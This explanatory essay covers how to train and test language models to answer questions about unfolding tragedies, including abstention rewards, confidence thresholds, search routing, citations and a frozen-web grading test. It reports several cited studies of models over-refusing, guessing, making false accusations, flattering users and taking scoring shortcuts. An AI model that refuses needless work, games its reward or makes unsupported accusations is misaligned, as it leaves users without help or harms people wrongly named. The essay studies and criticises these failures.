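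Other training methods can cause far more needless refusals. In one older method, developers find the questions that a model never gets right in 256 attempts and train it to answer those with "I don't know". After Wei and colleagues trained a model this way, it abstained on 91.3% of a set of school maths problems, although it had solved 83% of them before. The model trained with the three-level reward abstained on 2.7%. An assistant that learned restraint only from questions about murder suspects might similarly start refusing questions about road closures.

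A more precise approach makes the reward for abstaining depend on the question. In *TIAR* (2026), the ideal reward for "I don't know" is 1 − 2p, where p is the share of the model's attempts at that question that were right. Abstaining therefore earns −0.8 on a question the model gets right in 90% of its attempts and +0.8 on one it gets right in 10%.

Restraint may also weaken after training. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites evidence that abstention taught through example answers transfers poorly to other subjects, and that later fine-tuning can erode it. A company would have to test for restraint again after each update.

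#### One model with several thresholds

A penalty of one point for any error corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%, but naming a suspect requires a threshold of about 98%. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to follow any threshold t specified in the prompt. They started from the penalty Kalai and colleagues had proposed, which deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer.

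An earlier team had tried this, but its model abstained equally often whatever the threshold. He and colleagues traced the failure to a routine training step that subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the spread of the scores. If half the sampled answers are wrong and half say "I don't know", their scores are −1 and 0 at a 50% threshold, and −9 and 0 at a 90% threshold. The routine step turns both pairs of scores into −1 and +1, which erases the ninefold larger penalty for an error at the 90% threshold.

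He and colleagues removed the division. The large penalties then made training unstable, so they gradually scaled down all the scores at high thresholds. At a 90% threshold, a right answer ended up earning 0.1 points and a wrong one losing 0.9, which keeps the ratio of one to nine.

The model then abstained more often as the threshold rose from 10% to 90%. Abstentions increased from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the remaining questions increased from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested.

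On a test of obscure facts, a larger model had only about 8% of the answers in memory, and its accuracy averaged 37 percentage points below the threshold. A model's memory also lacks the details of an attack that happened this morning, so confidence training can't replace a web search.

The highest threshold He and colleagues used in training was 90%, and they tested thresholds up to 95% only on competition mathematics. A rival method trains a model to state its confidence with each answer, but in their tests it gave scores only in steps of 10 percentage points, too coarse to distinguish 92% from 98%. Neither method can therefore replace a fixed rule for naming suspects.

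### Searching and believing the results

A model rewarded only for right answers may learn to search every time. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested one such model, Search-R1, which searched for every question although it could have answered about 28% of them from memory. But if training subtracts points for each search, a model can raise its score by skipping searches it needs.

Lin and colleagues therefore trained a model separately to decide whether to search. They first taught it to answer questions both with and without a search. They then had it answer each training question several times from memory, and labelled the question "no search needed" if the model was right often enough. In the last stage, they rewarded the model for predicting the label. It searched far less than Search-R1 and lost only a little accuracy.

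This label could be dangerous for breaking news. Lin and colleagues used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which never changes, but answers about the news do. The answer to "Is Charlie Kirk alive?" was "yes" for 31 years before it changed, and a model that answered correctly from memory in training would have earned a reward for not searching. Developers should reward a search whenever the answer could have changed since the model's knowledge cutoff, even if the model's remembered answer was still correct during training. Always searching, as Search-R1 does, is inefficient, but it would have prevented some of the worst denials.

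A model also has to accept true reports about events after its cutoff, and some models get even the date wrong. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) quotes a user who asked Google's Nano Banana about the main events of December 2024. The model replied that the date was in the future, although Google gives the model's cutoff as June 2025. In *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026), a model dismissed a video of a real construction accident because the injury seemed "highly improbable". It also treated failed searches as a sign of fabrication, though the accident might have had little coverage in English.

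Models can be quick to accept false reports. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked six models 1,802 questions about events after their training cutoffs and gave them a passage containing a false answer. The models adopted the false answer 72–94% of the time.

Telling models to check the passage did not reliably help. With this instruction, Claude 3.7 Sonnet adopted fewer false answers (60.9% instead of 71.6%), but it also gave fewer right answers from true passages (56.0% instead of 71.6%). OpenAI's o4-mini adopted more false answers (94.2% instead of 80.5%). The same prompt also told models to answer from the passage or abstain, and further tests showed that giving the passage priority caused the increase in false answers.

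For older events, warning the models about misleading passages and telling them to prefer their own knowledge restored most of the correct answers lost under the checking prompt. The same instruction would work badly for breaking news, because a model that relies on its own knowledge will keep saying that someone who has just died is alive.

Lai and Huang tested prompts rather than training, but their results suggest what training examples should contain. Developers could pair true and false reports that are equally shocking and similar in style. If only one unconfirmed report exists, the right answer is the same whether the report is true or false: "One news agency reports this, and I have found no confirmation." Developers would reward the model for describing the evidence, not for judging whether the story sounds likely.

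Ordinary training may work against good sourcing. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites a study in which training models to follow instructions made them rely less on supplied text that conflicted with their memory.

### Sourcing

Training models by rewarding right answers does little to improve their citations. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) compared an ordinary model with three search models that other developers had trained from it in this way. Each model answered questions using five passages and cited one passage per sentence. The researchers then copied four words from an answer into a passage the model had not cited and asked the question again.

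In one case, the model correctly wrote that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added four words from the model's sentence to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, even though the article on Ledger was still available.

On one set of questions, the planted words drew the citation in 14.0% of cases for the ordinary model and 12.8–14.7% for the three search models. Results on the other sets were similar, though one search model did slightly worse than the ordinary one. Khan and Bhuyan could probably have detected a change of seven percentage points, so they can rule out a large improvement but not a small one.

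The experiment measures how easily a few words can trigger a citation, not how often ordinary citations are wrong. But many pages about breaking news repeat a claim's words without supporting it. A model that matches words could cite a fact check as proof of an accusation that the fact check rejects.

Rewarding citations seems to work better. In *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), some search models were rewarded for meeting criteria with cited evidence. They cited more pages and met more of the criteria than models trained only on final answers. They also ran more searches as training went on, while the other models increasingly took shortcuts. But more citations are useful only if they add evidence, and citing ten copies of one news agency's story adds no more than citing it once.

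*From Search to Decision* (Huang, Lu et al., 2026), a survey of how training affects search, distinguishes whether an answer agrees with a passage from whether the passage is reliable. A grader that checks only for agreement would give full marks to an answer that repeats a newspaper's false accusation. For an unfolding tragedy, the rubric also needs criteria for sourcing, such as whether the answer credits the original police statement and counts copied reports only once.

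### Loaded questions

Developers can use consistency training, which means writing several versions of a question and training the model to give the same facts in response to each. Phan and colleagues tested leading models and found that their tone differed between political sides. They use consistency training to reduce such differences.

For the Texas floods, one version of the question might be why Trump let those girls die, and another why Democrats are exploiting their deaths. The grader would list the factual claims in both answers and deduct points if only one answer mentioned the job cuts or the early warnings.

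Rewarding consistency alone would favour equally vague answers, so the rubric should also require the main facts and a correction of any false claim. The answers will therefore sometimes have to differ. If only one version of the question includes the false claim that forecasters sent no warning, only the answer to that version needs to correct it.

Training against sycophancy requires conversations of at least two turns. Suppose the model has said that police have not given a motive. In half the examples, the user replies that everyone knows the motive, and the model is rewarded for keeping its answer. In the other half, the user links to a new police statement, and the model is rewarded for checking the statement and updating its answer. Without the second half, the model might learn to reject corrections, which would be dangerous when a witness tells it about an attack it has no information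 on.

Training for restraint may help with questions that demand one of two answers. Wei and colleagues tested factual questions such as "Which is larger, A or B?", which models tend to guess at. The original model got 39.8% wrong. Their three-level reward reduced the error rate to 16.5%, while training on correct answers alone raised it to 48.5%. Demanding a "yes or no" about blame creates similar pressure to guess, but unlike questions about size, questions about blame often have no right answer, so the benefit for political questions could be much smaller.

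### Tone

Tone is easy to train, but Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmer models made more mistakes. They trained the models on conversations rewritten as examples of style, and nothing in that training rewarded accuracy.

If developers added a mark for facts to a mark for tone, a model could make up for a false reassurance with kindness. An answer scoring two out of five for facts and five for tone would tie with an accurate but stiff answer scoring five and two. It would be better to award marks for tone only if the answer contains no unsupported claim. Training would then reward the kindest and clearest of the accurate answers.

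The training examples should vary the user while keeping the facts fixed. For the question about the market attack, a response to the frightened resident would gain marks for putting safety advice first, and a response to the woman looking for her brother would lose marks for offering condolences too early.

Companies can also train a model to have a general character, as Anthropic does with Claude's constitution. This may help in situations that no rubric covers, but words such as "caring" can fit several different responses. If a man hears helicopters after an attack, a caring assistant might reassure him or warn him that police have not caught the attacker.

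### When a written rule gives uneven results

Models do not reliably follow written instructions, even clear ones. The earlier attempt at confidence thresholds produced a model that ignored the number in its prompt, and *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* cites a study in which reasoning models followed familiar patterns instead of explicit instructions.

Longer guidelines can cause problems too. For the news test LiveNewsBench, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 detailed guidelines for writing questions, then had it check whether the questions complied. A person still rejected about 15% of the questions that passed all the automated checks. A second person judged a sample of 100 using the same guidelines and disagreed with the first on 8% of them. A grader for "be careful with unverified claims" would probably be less consistent, since that rule is much vaguer.

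Instructions that combine two aims can lead a model to do the opposite of what was asked. Lai and Huang found 877 questions about older events that o4-mini answered correctly whether the passage it was given was true or false. After they told it to check the passage and then either answer from it or abstain, it adopted the false passage's answer and refused to answer from the true one on 195 of these questions.

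Before training on a rule, a company could ask several people to grade the same 100 answers against it. If the rule were "Avoid naming unconfirmed suspects," they would probably disagree about an answer that says a named man is "reportedly" the attacker. "Do not name a private person as a suspect until police, prosecutors or a court have done so" would leave less room for disagreement. Any remaining disagreements would show where the rule needs an exception or clearer wording.

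### Why grading with hindsight goes wrong

In most of these experiments, the grader knew the right answer, but an hour after an attack, nobody may know it. Developers could wait until investigators finish and then grade early answers against the final facts, but this can reward guesses and punish careful answers.

Suppose that 60% of the vehicle attacks in a training set turned out to be terrorism. If a right answer scores one point and a wrong one scores minus one, always answering "terrorism" scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average. Answering that police have not given a motive scores zero. Training would therefore teach the model to infer the motive from earlier attacks, which it should avoid doing.

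Grading with hindsight can also penalize an accurate report. An assistant that reported the first police estimate of how many people had life-threatening injuries in the Huntingdon stabbing, with its source and time, would lose marks because police later lowered the number.

There is a reasonable case for scoring answers against later facts, because luck averages out over many events and a larger penalty for errors would remove the incentive to make the 60% guess. Later facts are also the right way to score a forecast. But someone who asks what happened usually wants to know what people have established, and an accusation made before there is any evidence exposes a person to threats even if it turns out to be right. There are also far fewer tragedies than maths problems to average over, and some motives never become known because the attacker dies.

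Using a language model as the grader doesn't solve this, because it may have no more information than the model it is grading. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, gave four models individual passages from news after their training cutoffs and asked whether each was a fabrication. The models flagged 98% of the invented articles but also 46% of the genuine passages, so a grader like this would often treat a true report of an assassination as a hoax.

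The models could detect some difference between the invented passages and the others. When the researchers told them that exactly one of five passages was invented, they identified it 94% of the time. Graders in practice don't get that hint, so they need a dated record of what officials and reporters had established.

LiveNewsBench leaves out questions whose answers may change. It supplies more than 600 questions for training search models, and training on them could make a model better at finding news without teaching it what to do when the death toll is still rising.

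*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) comes closer to what unfolding tragedies require. Its training uses critiques that judge each claim by what people could have known at a given date. For example, a model may say that an event is scheduled for after that date, but not that it happened. An answer counts as wrong if even one claim depends on later information. For a tragedy, the cutoff would have to be an hour instead of a date, and the grader would also have to separate official statements from the rumours online at that hour.

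### A test that freezes the web

Imagine an explosion at a ferry terminal. Developers save copies of the web one hour, six hours and 48 hours later, and give the assistant only the pages available at each point. Each time, a user asks, "Is it safe to go there, how many died and who did it?"

| Time after the explosion | What the saved pages support |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | Police tell people to keep away. They say some people have died, but give no number or cause. A viral post calls a dock worker the bomber. |
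| 6 hours | The terminal is closed. Police report seven deaths and still give no cause. The rumour is spreading. |
| 48 hours | The terminal is still closed. Police have lowered the toll to six after a double count. Investigators say gas caused the explosion, and the dock worker was one of the injured. |

An answer earns two marks for giving the current safety advice, one mark for reporting what officials have said about the deaths, and one mark for reporting what they have said about the cause. If officials have not given a cause, the answer earns that last mark by saying so. It loses one mark for each unsupported claim, but ten for naming someone as the culprit without an official source.

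After one hour, the guesser passes on the safety advice, then says that the dock worker killed six people with a bomb. It earns two marks and loses one for the bomb, one for the number and ten for the accusation. After six hours, it adds the official toll but repeats the bomb claim and the worker's name. By 48 hours, it gives the correct account. The refuser says each time that it can't discuss the event. The careful answerer reports what officials have said, but after 48 hours it is still too cautious and leaves out the cause.

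| Assistant | 1 hour | 6 hours | 48 hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | −10 | −8 | 4 | −14 |
| Refuser | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful answerer | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |

A grader using the final facts would have rewarded the guesser for saying "six" in the first hour and marked the careful answerer wrong for reporting seven deaths that afternoon. The size of the penalties also affects what the model learns. Without the ten-point penalty, the guesser would score six, more than the refuser, so training would favour making false accusations over refusing to answer.

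It is difficult to save web pages as they stood at a given time. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) warns that a page can keep its original date after an editor adds later facts, as often happens with live blogs. Its search system has a language model read each result and remove any that describe later events. Copies archived at the time would be safer, since a filter can miss a revised death toll. The archive should also include rumours that people later deleted, or the test will be too easy. Developers should replace the names of wrongly accused people with invented ones.

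The event must also be absent from the model's training data. A company's stated cutoff is a weak guarantee of this, because *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) finds that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past that date. Developers should therefore choose events that happened after the model's release.

The test should also include events where the early rumour turned out to be true, or the model could learn to call every rumour false. It should include others where officials made mistakes, as when the university told students after the Kirk shooting that a suspect was in custody. An answer that attributed this claim to the university and said when it was made would earn full marks, but one that told students they were safe would not. Developers could use the same scoring for training, as long as they kept some events aside for testing.

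### What the product has to do

Training can improve how a model uses the pages it gets, but whether it gets any may depend on search routing, the step that determines whether to run a search. Instead of leaving that choice to the model, a company can keep a list of places and people in the latest news and force a search whenever a question mentions one. If Huntingdon were on the list, a question about why a train stopped there would trigger a search. The company could update the list every few minutes, much faster than it could retrain a model.

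Better sources can also help more than a better model. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to rate more than 6,000 political claims on PolitiFact's six-point scale. Standard models scored about 0.1–0.3 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. Web search raised scores moderately. Giving the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles raised scores by 233% on average, and GPT-4o reached 0.90.

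The task was much easier than judging breaking news, because the summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, which don't exist in the first hour after an attack. A company could still license reports from news agencies and broadcasters with people at the scene, and receive their corrections directly. Training can't replace that access, because a model can't cite a report that its search tool isn't allowed to open.

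The product also has to supply reliable times. A model can learn to write "as of 5:20 pm", but only if the search tool passes on when police made the statement and when the page last changed. The interface could take these times directly from the source and show them beside each claim, so that the model can't invent them.

The date given in a model's prompt can affect its answers. In *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), a small Llama model scored about 19 to 21 percentage points lower on two tests when its prompt gave the date as 1941 or 1963, largely because it refused to answer. Four other kinds of model had no significant drop. Companies are unlikely to set a date that old, but leaving the date out or getting it wrong could make a model more likely to dismiss real news as impossible.

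Training can teach a model to begin with a correction when a user returns to a conversation, but finding and notifying users who read a false accusation and don't return requires a feature in the product itself.
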